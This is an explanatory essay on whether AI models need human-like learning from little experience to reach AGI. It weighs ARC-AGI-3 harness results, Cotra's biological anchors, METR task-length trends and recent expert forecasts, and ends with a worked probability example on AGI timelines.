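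The platonic view could be right about how suppliers behave in general and still not help the coordinator much, because even someone who understood small businesses perfectly wouldn't know which one lost its driver on Tuesday. So Sutton and Javed seem clearly right that a useful machine has to keep taking in new information, but this doesn't mean the information has to change the machine's weights.

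Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, made the idea mathematically precise. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The world is always larger than the agent it contains, however large the agent is. They define a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable to the agent from its experience. They show that under this goal, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could have.

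That result is less damaging to today's models than it sounds. Lewandowski and colleagues chose the goal to measure continual adaptation, so an agent that stopped adapting was bound to do badly, but an employer only wants the projects finished. Their agent learns by updating an internal state, which they suggest viewing as a network's weights, but a growing context also changes with experience. In their experiments, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks, which are simpler and less expressive, adapted better as they got larger.

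Dupoux and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They argue that a larger training set can't fix the mismatch between training and real life, because real life always contains unseen cases and keeps changing. They propose a machine with three parts. System A learns by watching, and System B learns by acting. System M selects which of the two should be learning at each moment and from what, a job engineers do now.

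They suggest building all three parts by a kind of artificial evolution. An inner loop lets a machine learn over a simulated lifetime, and an outer loop adjusts the design the machine starts with. But each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, and it might need millions. This partly explains why they think we are "probably decades away" from fully autonomous learning of broad scope.

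They give no calculation to support "decades", and the estimate is for a very ambitious target. They compare models with a child who learns a whole language after birth, and by that standard they regard today's methods of adapting a model during use as minor variations on a rigid system. The coordinator's employer has a much lower standard. The coordinator arrived with a language and 20 years of general knowledge, and only had to learn how one firm works.

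### What ARC-AGI-3 tested

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a machine can learn something unfamiliar as it goes along. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

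ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what information the model receives at each step. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's context management, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compacts long sessions.

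| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in every row and column, so the difference between the columns comes from what the model could keep from its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points. The better runs also cost less, because the model didn't have to work out the same conclusions again.

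OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize measured a similar effect with Astra and now reports both kinds of result. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

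These results support the optimists' view that a model with fixed weights can learn a new task from little experience, and anyone who disagrees now has to explain why these games don't count. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

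The standard scores also give Patel some support. Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes, even though the world was simple enough to describe in a compact code it invented. The coordinator's firm is much harder to describe in notes.

The games are also very different from a job. ARC Prize says they are deterministic, closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. Human testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes per game, while the coordinator's six months last more than 6,000 times as long as one game. A developer can also create unlimited similar games and replay them at will, so success on them doesn't show whether practice on repeatable tasks would prepare a model for an election.

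### Real projects and the forecast for 2026

Freelance work is closer to a real job. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents 240 projects that human freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That was nearly a year before Astra came out, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

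It is also weak evidence for the argument from local experience. Each project came with a brief and the necessary files, so the freelancer didn't need months of experience with the client. The agents mostly failed because their work was unfinished or poor, which fits Greenblatt's view that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back in 2025. A proper test of Patel's argument would keep a model in one firm for six months and compare its work in the sixth month with its work in the first.

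Some people expected this problem to be solved by now. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google had also published designs in which part of a model keeps learning. One of them, Titans, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen.

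Douglas's forecast looks doubtful, with nearly three months of 2026 left, if it means that models in general use will keep updating their weights without losing old skills. In June Patel still called learning on the job the next big breakthrough, and Sutton complained this year that a deployed model's weights "never change". No public result since then clearly meets that standard. If "satisfying" only means that a model can learn something new and use it well for the rest of a task, Astra's scores are fairly strong evidence for the forecast, at least for tasks that take a person ten minutes.

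## How should the argument change a forecast of when AGI arrives?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast that uses a human lifetime of learning as an input. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", which she associated with a jump in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She guessed how much computation the training would take, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), by comparing it with quantities from biology, then estimated when that much would become affordable. Her median date was 2052.

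### The lifetime anchor

One of her comparisons, the lifetime anchor, is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and about age 32, when she assumed people reach their most productive. She put the brain at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping at age 18 instead of 32 would cut the total by less than half, which hardly matters when the estimate of the brain's speed could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

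Cotra expected a machine to need more than the anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP. Models already needed far more data than a person gets, and she calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of data. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that developers would have to supply somehow. She also cited an informal comparison in which manufactured things took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She multiplied the anchor "somewhat arbitrarily" by about 1,000, which gives a median of 10²⁷ FLOP with a long tail of higher values.

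Even after that adjustment, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million, and at that price many companies could have afforded ten or a hundred times as much compute. If that were enough to train a machine that transformed the economy, she thought, somebody would probably have done it already.

Most of the weight went to anchors that assume machines learn the way neural networks did in 2020. For these she used a formula:

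training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses for each second of experience. H, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It might be seconds or minutes for a reply to a customer, and years for a Senate race. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with its number of weights, P. Her median estimate of the training computation ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons to 10³⁸ with long ones.

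| Anchor | Weight | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | Machines learn about as efficiently as a child, with a 1,000-fold allowance |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | Seconds or minutes of experience per example |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | Hours or days per example |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | Months or years per example |
| Genome | 10% | Long horizons, but only about as many things to learn as the genome has bytes |
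| Evolution | 10% | As much computation as all animal brains have ever done, about 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| None of these | 10% | More than evolution |

So Cotra had already accounted for much of the sceptical argument, by assuming that slow learning increases the computation needed for training. The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors also assume that a machine must acquire some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning quickly from little data. She gives these three anchors a combined weight of 35%, which is the closest her report comes to a probability for the efficiency version of premise 3.

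### Machines have passed the raw figure

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the lifetime anchor. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the anchor and half of Cotra's adjusted figure. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and says that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025, but companies rarely publish how much computation they use. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

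The hardware would allow AI training to use many human lifetimes' worth of brain computation. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That would be about 4,500 lifetimes of brain computation a month.

Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 is AGI by any of the usual definitions, so a lifetime's worth of brain computation is clearly not enough with present methods. The evidence against the anchor is even stronger after accounting for better training methods, since Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁷ FLOP was for the methods of 2020. If developers have needed a third as much computation each year as the year before for the same result, as Epoch's figures imply, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would have taken about 240 times as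 much computation, or 10²⁹ FLOP. That is over 100 times the adjusted median. Cotra was probably right to give the anchor so little weight.

None of this counts much against sceptics who think machines lack the right experience, or a good way of learning from it, because FLOP measure arithmetic, which these sceptics never said machines lacked. But this does rule out one version of the argument, in which AGI is far off because no computer can do as much computation as a growing brain.

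### Why her date was probably too late

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander examined why the forecast of the 2050s had come to look so late. Cotra had predicted fairly well how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. She expected an improvement of about 30% a year, but Epoch's later data put it at about 200%.

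Effective compute measures how much computation developers use, adjusted for how efficiently they use it. Cotra assumed it would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as computation grew about 3.6-fold and efficiency 3.0-fold. When John Crox, an analyst, put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the successor's forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

She had relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower, because nobody can optimise directly for a machine that doesn't exist. She warned that she had researched this part of the model least. Later work found that the rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

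The correction matters for anyone who treats inefficient learning as a matter of cost. Suppose machines need 1,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same things. The delay is the time that effective compute takes to grow 1,000-fold:

log 1,000 ÷ log 3.6 ≈ 5.4 years

log 1,000 ÷ log 10.7 ≈ 2.9 years

While exponential growth lasts, even a huge inefficiency adds only a short delay. That growth may not last, since spending can't triple forever. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate that language models will have used up the public stock of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Effective compute also includes savings in computation, so a method that processes the same text with a third of the arithmetic counts as progress even though the model learns no more from each word.

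It is too early to call the corrected model accurate. Astral Codex Ten observes that 2030 matches what people in the field currently expect, but AGI has not arrived, so nobody can compare either date with the truth.

### How human efficiency could bring AGI closer

The efficiency version of the argument is usually a reason to expect AGI to arrive late, but it also implies that AGI would be cheap to train once somebody found out how people learn from so little data.

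In *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), Steven Byrnes assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that somebody will eventually discover it. He thought there was more than about a 25% chance that, within ten years of the discovery, developers would have systems that could train AGI for less than $10 million. Deep learning took seven years to get from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2, and he expected a new method to develop faster because the chips, money and trained engineers would already be there.

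Byrnes rejects Cotra's 1,000-fold adjustment for a machine that uses the brain's learning algorithm, because such a machine should need about as much data as a brain. He also thinks the adjustment counts the same inefficiency twice, since the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second already includes the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate neurons. The true factor might even be less than one. A laptop can multiply two numbers with far less work than it would need to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, a programmer could replace 30 neurons that produce a steady rhythm with one line of code for a sine wave.

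All of this depends on his assumptions, which he says he doesn't exactly believe, and he gives no estimate of how long the discovery would take. A sceptic could accept the argument and still expect to wait 40 years. But the sceptic would be waiting for an idea and then a few years of engineering, rather than for decades of gradual improvement. The better people are at learning from little data, the less computation the idea would require.

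In 2022, Jacob Cannell used the same human lifetime to argue that AGI could arrive early without any new idea. In his model, a system's capability depends mostly on the total computation used to train it, whether the system is a brain or a machine. He ranked a small set of examples by training computation, with a honey bee at 10¹⁷ operations, a raven at 2 × 10²², GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and an adult human at 10²⁵, and thought the order roughly matched their intelligence. He extrapolated the growth in computation and estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

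GPT-4 reached Cannell's computation figure for a human in 2023 and Grok 4 exceeded it 50-fold, so computation alone has been a poor guide to when AGI arrives. Cannell allowed that developers might also need new algorithms, but he thought ideas cost little compared with the hardware for testing them. His ranking also rests on his own judgement of how a program that plays Minecraft compares with a cat. Still, he and Byrnes both start from the same fact as the sceptics, that a person learns an enormous amount in 20 or 30 years. Cannell reaches an earlier date than Cotra did, and Byrnes, although he gives no date, concludes that AGI could plausibly follow within ten years of the right discovery. The fact alone evidently doesn't determine whether a forecast should be earlier or later.

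### Where current forecasters disagree

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the question of whether AGI needs fundamentally new methods "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. Most forecasters who think a machine must learn as efficiently as a person say that new methods are needed.

The Effective Altruism Forum sceptic, who gives AGI less than 1 chance in 1,000 by the end of 2032, thinks that nobody knows what the new method is and that seven years would be too short to turn it into AGI even if someone found it soon. One reply was that almost everyone in 2018 would have said the same about language models, which went from a few obscure papers to expert-level exam results in seven years. The sceptic answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI. That is a fair answer, but it only makes a quick success less likely and doesn't justify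 a probability below 1 in 1,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts is much less certain but also expects a long wait. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median year for AGI was 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026. The definition was demanding, since a machine had to beat a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the institute's June 2026 summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if they do agree gives about 40%, so the panel's overall median is later than 2050.

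In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a machine would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His forecast is mostly about continual learning. Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with most of Patel's essay and that the forecast was their only serious disagreement. He gave even odds by the end of 2028.

Demis Hassabis agrees with Patel that something is missing, but is now more optimistic about the date. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October 2026 he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. In April he had named continual learning and memory among the problems researchers still had to solve, so he evidently thinks they can solve these in two or three years. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments' attention. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised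 his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has the earliest dates of all, though for narrower milestones than AGI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with that system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI.

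| Forecaster | Forecast | Human-like learning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum sceptic, 2025 | Under 0.1% for AGI by the end of 2032 | Necessary, and nobody knows how to build it |
| Patel, 2025 | 50% by 2032 for learning any white-collar job as a person does | Necessary for most jobs, and some years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Median of 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | No shared position |
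| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Still missing, but soon to be solved |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | AI will help to find whatever is missing |

The forecasts in these rows are for different things. An automated researcher doesn't need to know anything about a particular supplier, and the panel's machine has to be cheap as well as capable. Jason Lee complains that another prominent prediction, "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, has no definition, so nobody will be able to score it.

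Recent track records favour forecasters who gave earlier dates, at least modestly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to make the panel's date somewhat earlier. However, 18 months of fast progress on things models do well is weak evidence of how long it will take to supply something they lack.

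### What task lengths can predict

Many of the early forecasts rely on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a length of at least 16 hours, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

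The project coordinator's first six months were about 1,040 hours of work, or 65 times as long as 16 hours. Task length would have to double six times to grow that much. If each doubling takes four months, a model would reach six-month tasks in spring 2028.

But a six-month task is different from six months of experience. Benchmark tasks have to be ones that an outsider can start from written instructions, so that people and models can attempt the same task. The coordinator's difficulty was that nobody could have written such instructions. A model that can do a very long project from a complete brief might still need to learn a firm's habits, though being able to keep track of months of work would presumably help.

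Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in using the trend in task length even to predict automated programming. Nobody knows what task length a model needs to replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether task length will grow faster over time, which makes a large difference to the predicted date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

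Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the research tasks AI can reliably handle there are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The gap was also widening, because the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' reliance on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are usually tidier than real ones. This is some of the best evidence that messy, local work remains harder for machines than benchmarks suggest, although five months is a short period for judging a growth rate.

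### Could AI find the missing method?

In reply to Patel, Kokotajlo argued that machines will first become superhuman programmers, which doesn't require learning well on the job, and then speed up AI research. A learning method that seems likely to be invented in 2032 might then arrive within a year. Greenblatt similarly expects full automation of AI research before machines match the best people at learning from little data. If they are right, AGI could arrive earlier than the sceptics expect, even if the sceptics are right about what it requires.

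AI research suits present models unusually well. Someone looking for a more efficient learning method can train a small model on a fixed amount of text, measure its error and try again, as competitors in BabyLM do. This work doesn't require understanding people such as suppliers or voters. The experiments are easy to repeat and have a clear score, like the games at which machines have done best.

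The strongest recent evidence is METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, reported by Lifland and colleagues. METR thinks the company is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in their 2027 scenario. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt that any would change the conclusion.

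Naam's data suggest the opposite, but the two findings may be compatible. He used very little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail, so the two findings mostly describe different companies. AI could also speed up a laboratory substantially by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones.

A more important uncertainty is whether faster programming would help researchers find a fundamental breakthrough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the position that such a breakthrough needs creative leaps that current systems cannot reliably make, so people have to make it first. If so, faster programming would improve existing methods, but finding the missing one might take as long as ever. Ideas that work in small models also often fail in large ones, and testing them at full size takes hardware, which AI cannot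 produce by writing code. The evidence justifies including a speed-up in a forecast, but not assuming that it will solve every problem by 2028.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, chosen to be simple, and are not estimates. Suppose that one of two things is true:

- AGI does not need human-like efficiency. It then arrives at some point between the start of 2028 and the start of 2034, and every date in that range is equally likely.
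- AGI does need it. Researchers then have a 5% chance each year, starting in 2027, of finding the missing method, and AGI follows at once.

Call the probability of the second possibility n, for "need". For any date t from 2028 to 2034, the chance that AGI has arrived is

(1 − n) × (t − 2028) ÷ 6 + n × (1 − 0.95^(t − 2027))

After the start of 2034 the first part stays at 1 − n. The median is the date at which the total reaches 50%.

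| Probability that AGI needs human-like efficiency | Median date | Chance of no AGI by the start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2031 | 0% |
| 20% | 2031 | 6% |
| 50% | 2032 | 15% |
| 80% | 2036 | 25% |
| 100% | 2040 | 31% |

Someone whose belief in the sceptical argument rises from 20% to 50% should move their median forecast later by only about a year, but should more than double their chance of a very long wait. If no method is missing, the forecast has AGI arriving by 2034. The chance of no AGI by 2050 therefore comes entirely from the case where a method is missing. If n is the probability of that case, the chance is n × 0.95²³, or about 0.31n, so each ten-point rise in n adds about three points to it. The median stays within the early range until n passes about 72%, because until then at least half of the probability falls in that range. Above 72%, the median moves later quickly.

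The yearly chance of 5% is the least certain number here. If AI made the search 1.7 times as fast from 2027 onwards, that chance would rise to a little over 8%. With n at 50%, the chance of no AGI by 2050 would then fall from 15% to 7%, and the median would be about seven months earlier. If engineers instead needed five years to turn the method into AGI, in line with Byrnes's guesses, the chance of no AGI by 2050 would rise to 20% and the median would be about a year later. In both cases, much of the disagreement between forecasters would be about the chance of a late arrival.

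An argument that progress toward AGI will be slow rather than blocked has a different effect. Hugh-Jones thinks developers will have to work through the professions gradually. Suppose this stretches the early range to 2028–2040. With n at 50%, the median moves from 2032 to 2035, but the chance of no AGI by 2050 stays at 15%.

The Forum sceptic's forecast, a chance of AGI below 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032, requires a lot of confidence. With the example's dates for the early range, n must be above 99.8%, and the yearly chance of finding the method and turning it into AGI must be below about 1 in 6,000. The sceptic would no doubt reject the early dates too, but would then need to be nearly certain that no combination of present methods will produce AGI by 2033. The evidence on sample efficiency is strong, but it doesn't support that much certainty about what AGI requires.

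The forecast should also change as time passes without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2031, half of the probability in the early range will have been ruled out, compared with less than a fifth under the other possibility. Someone who began with n at 50% should then raise it to 62%. If AGI still has not arrived in 2034, they should conclude, in this example, that the missing method was necessary.
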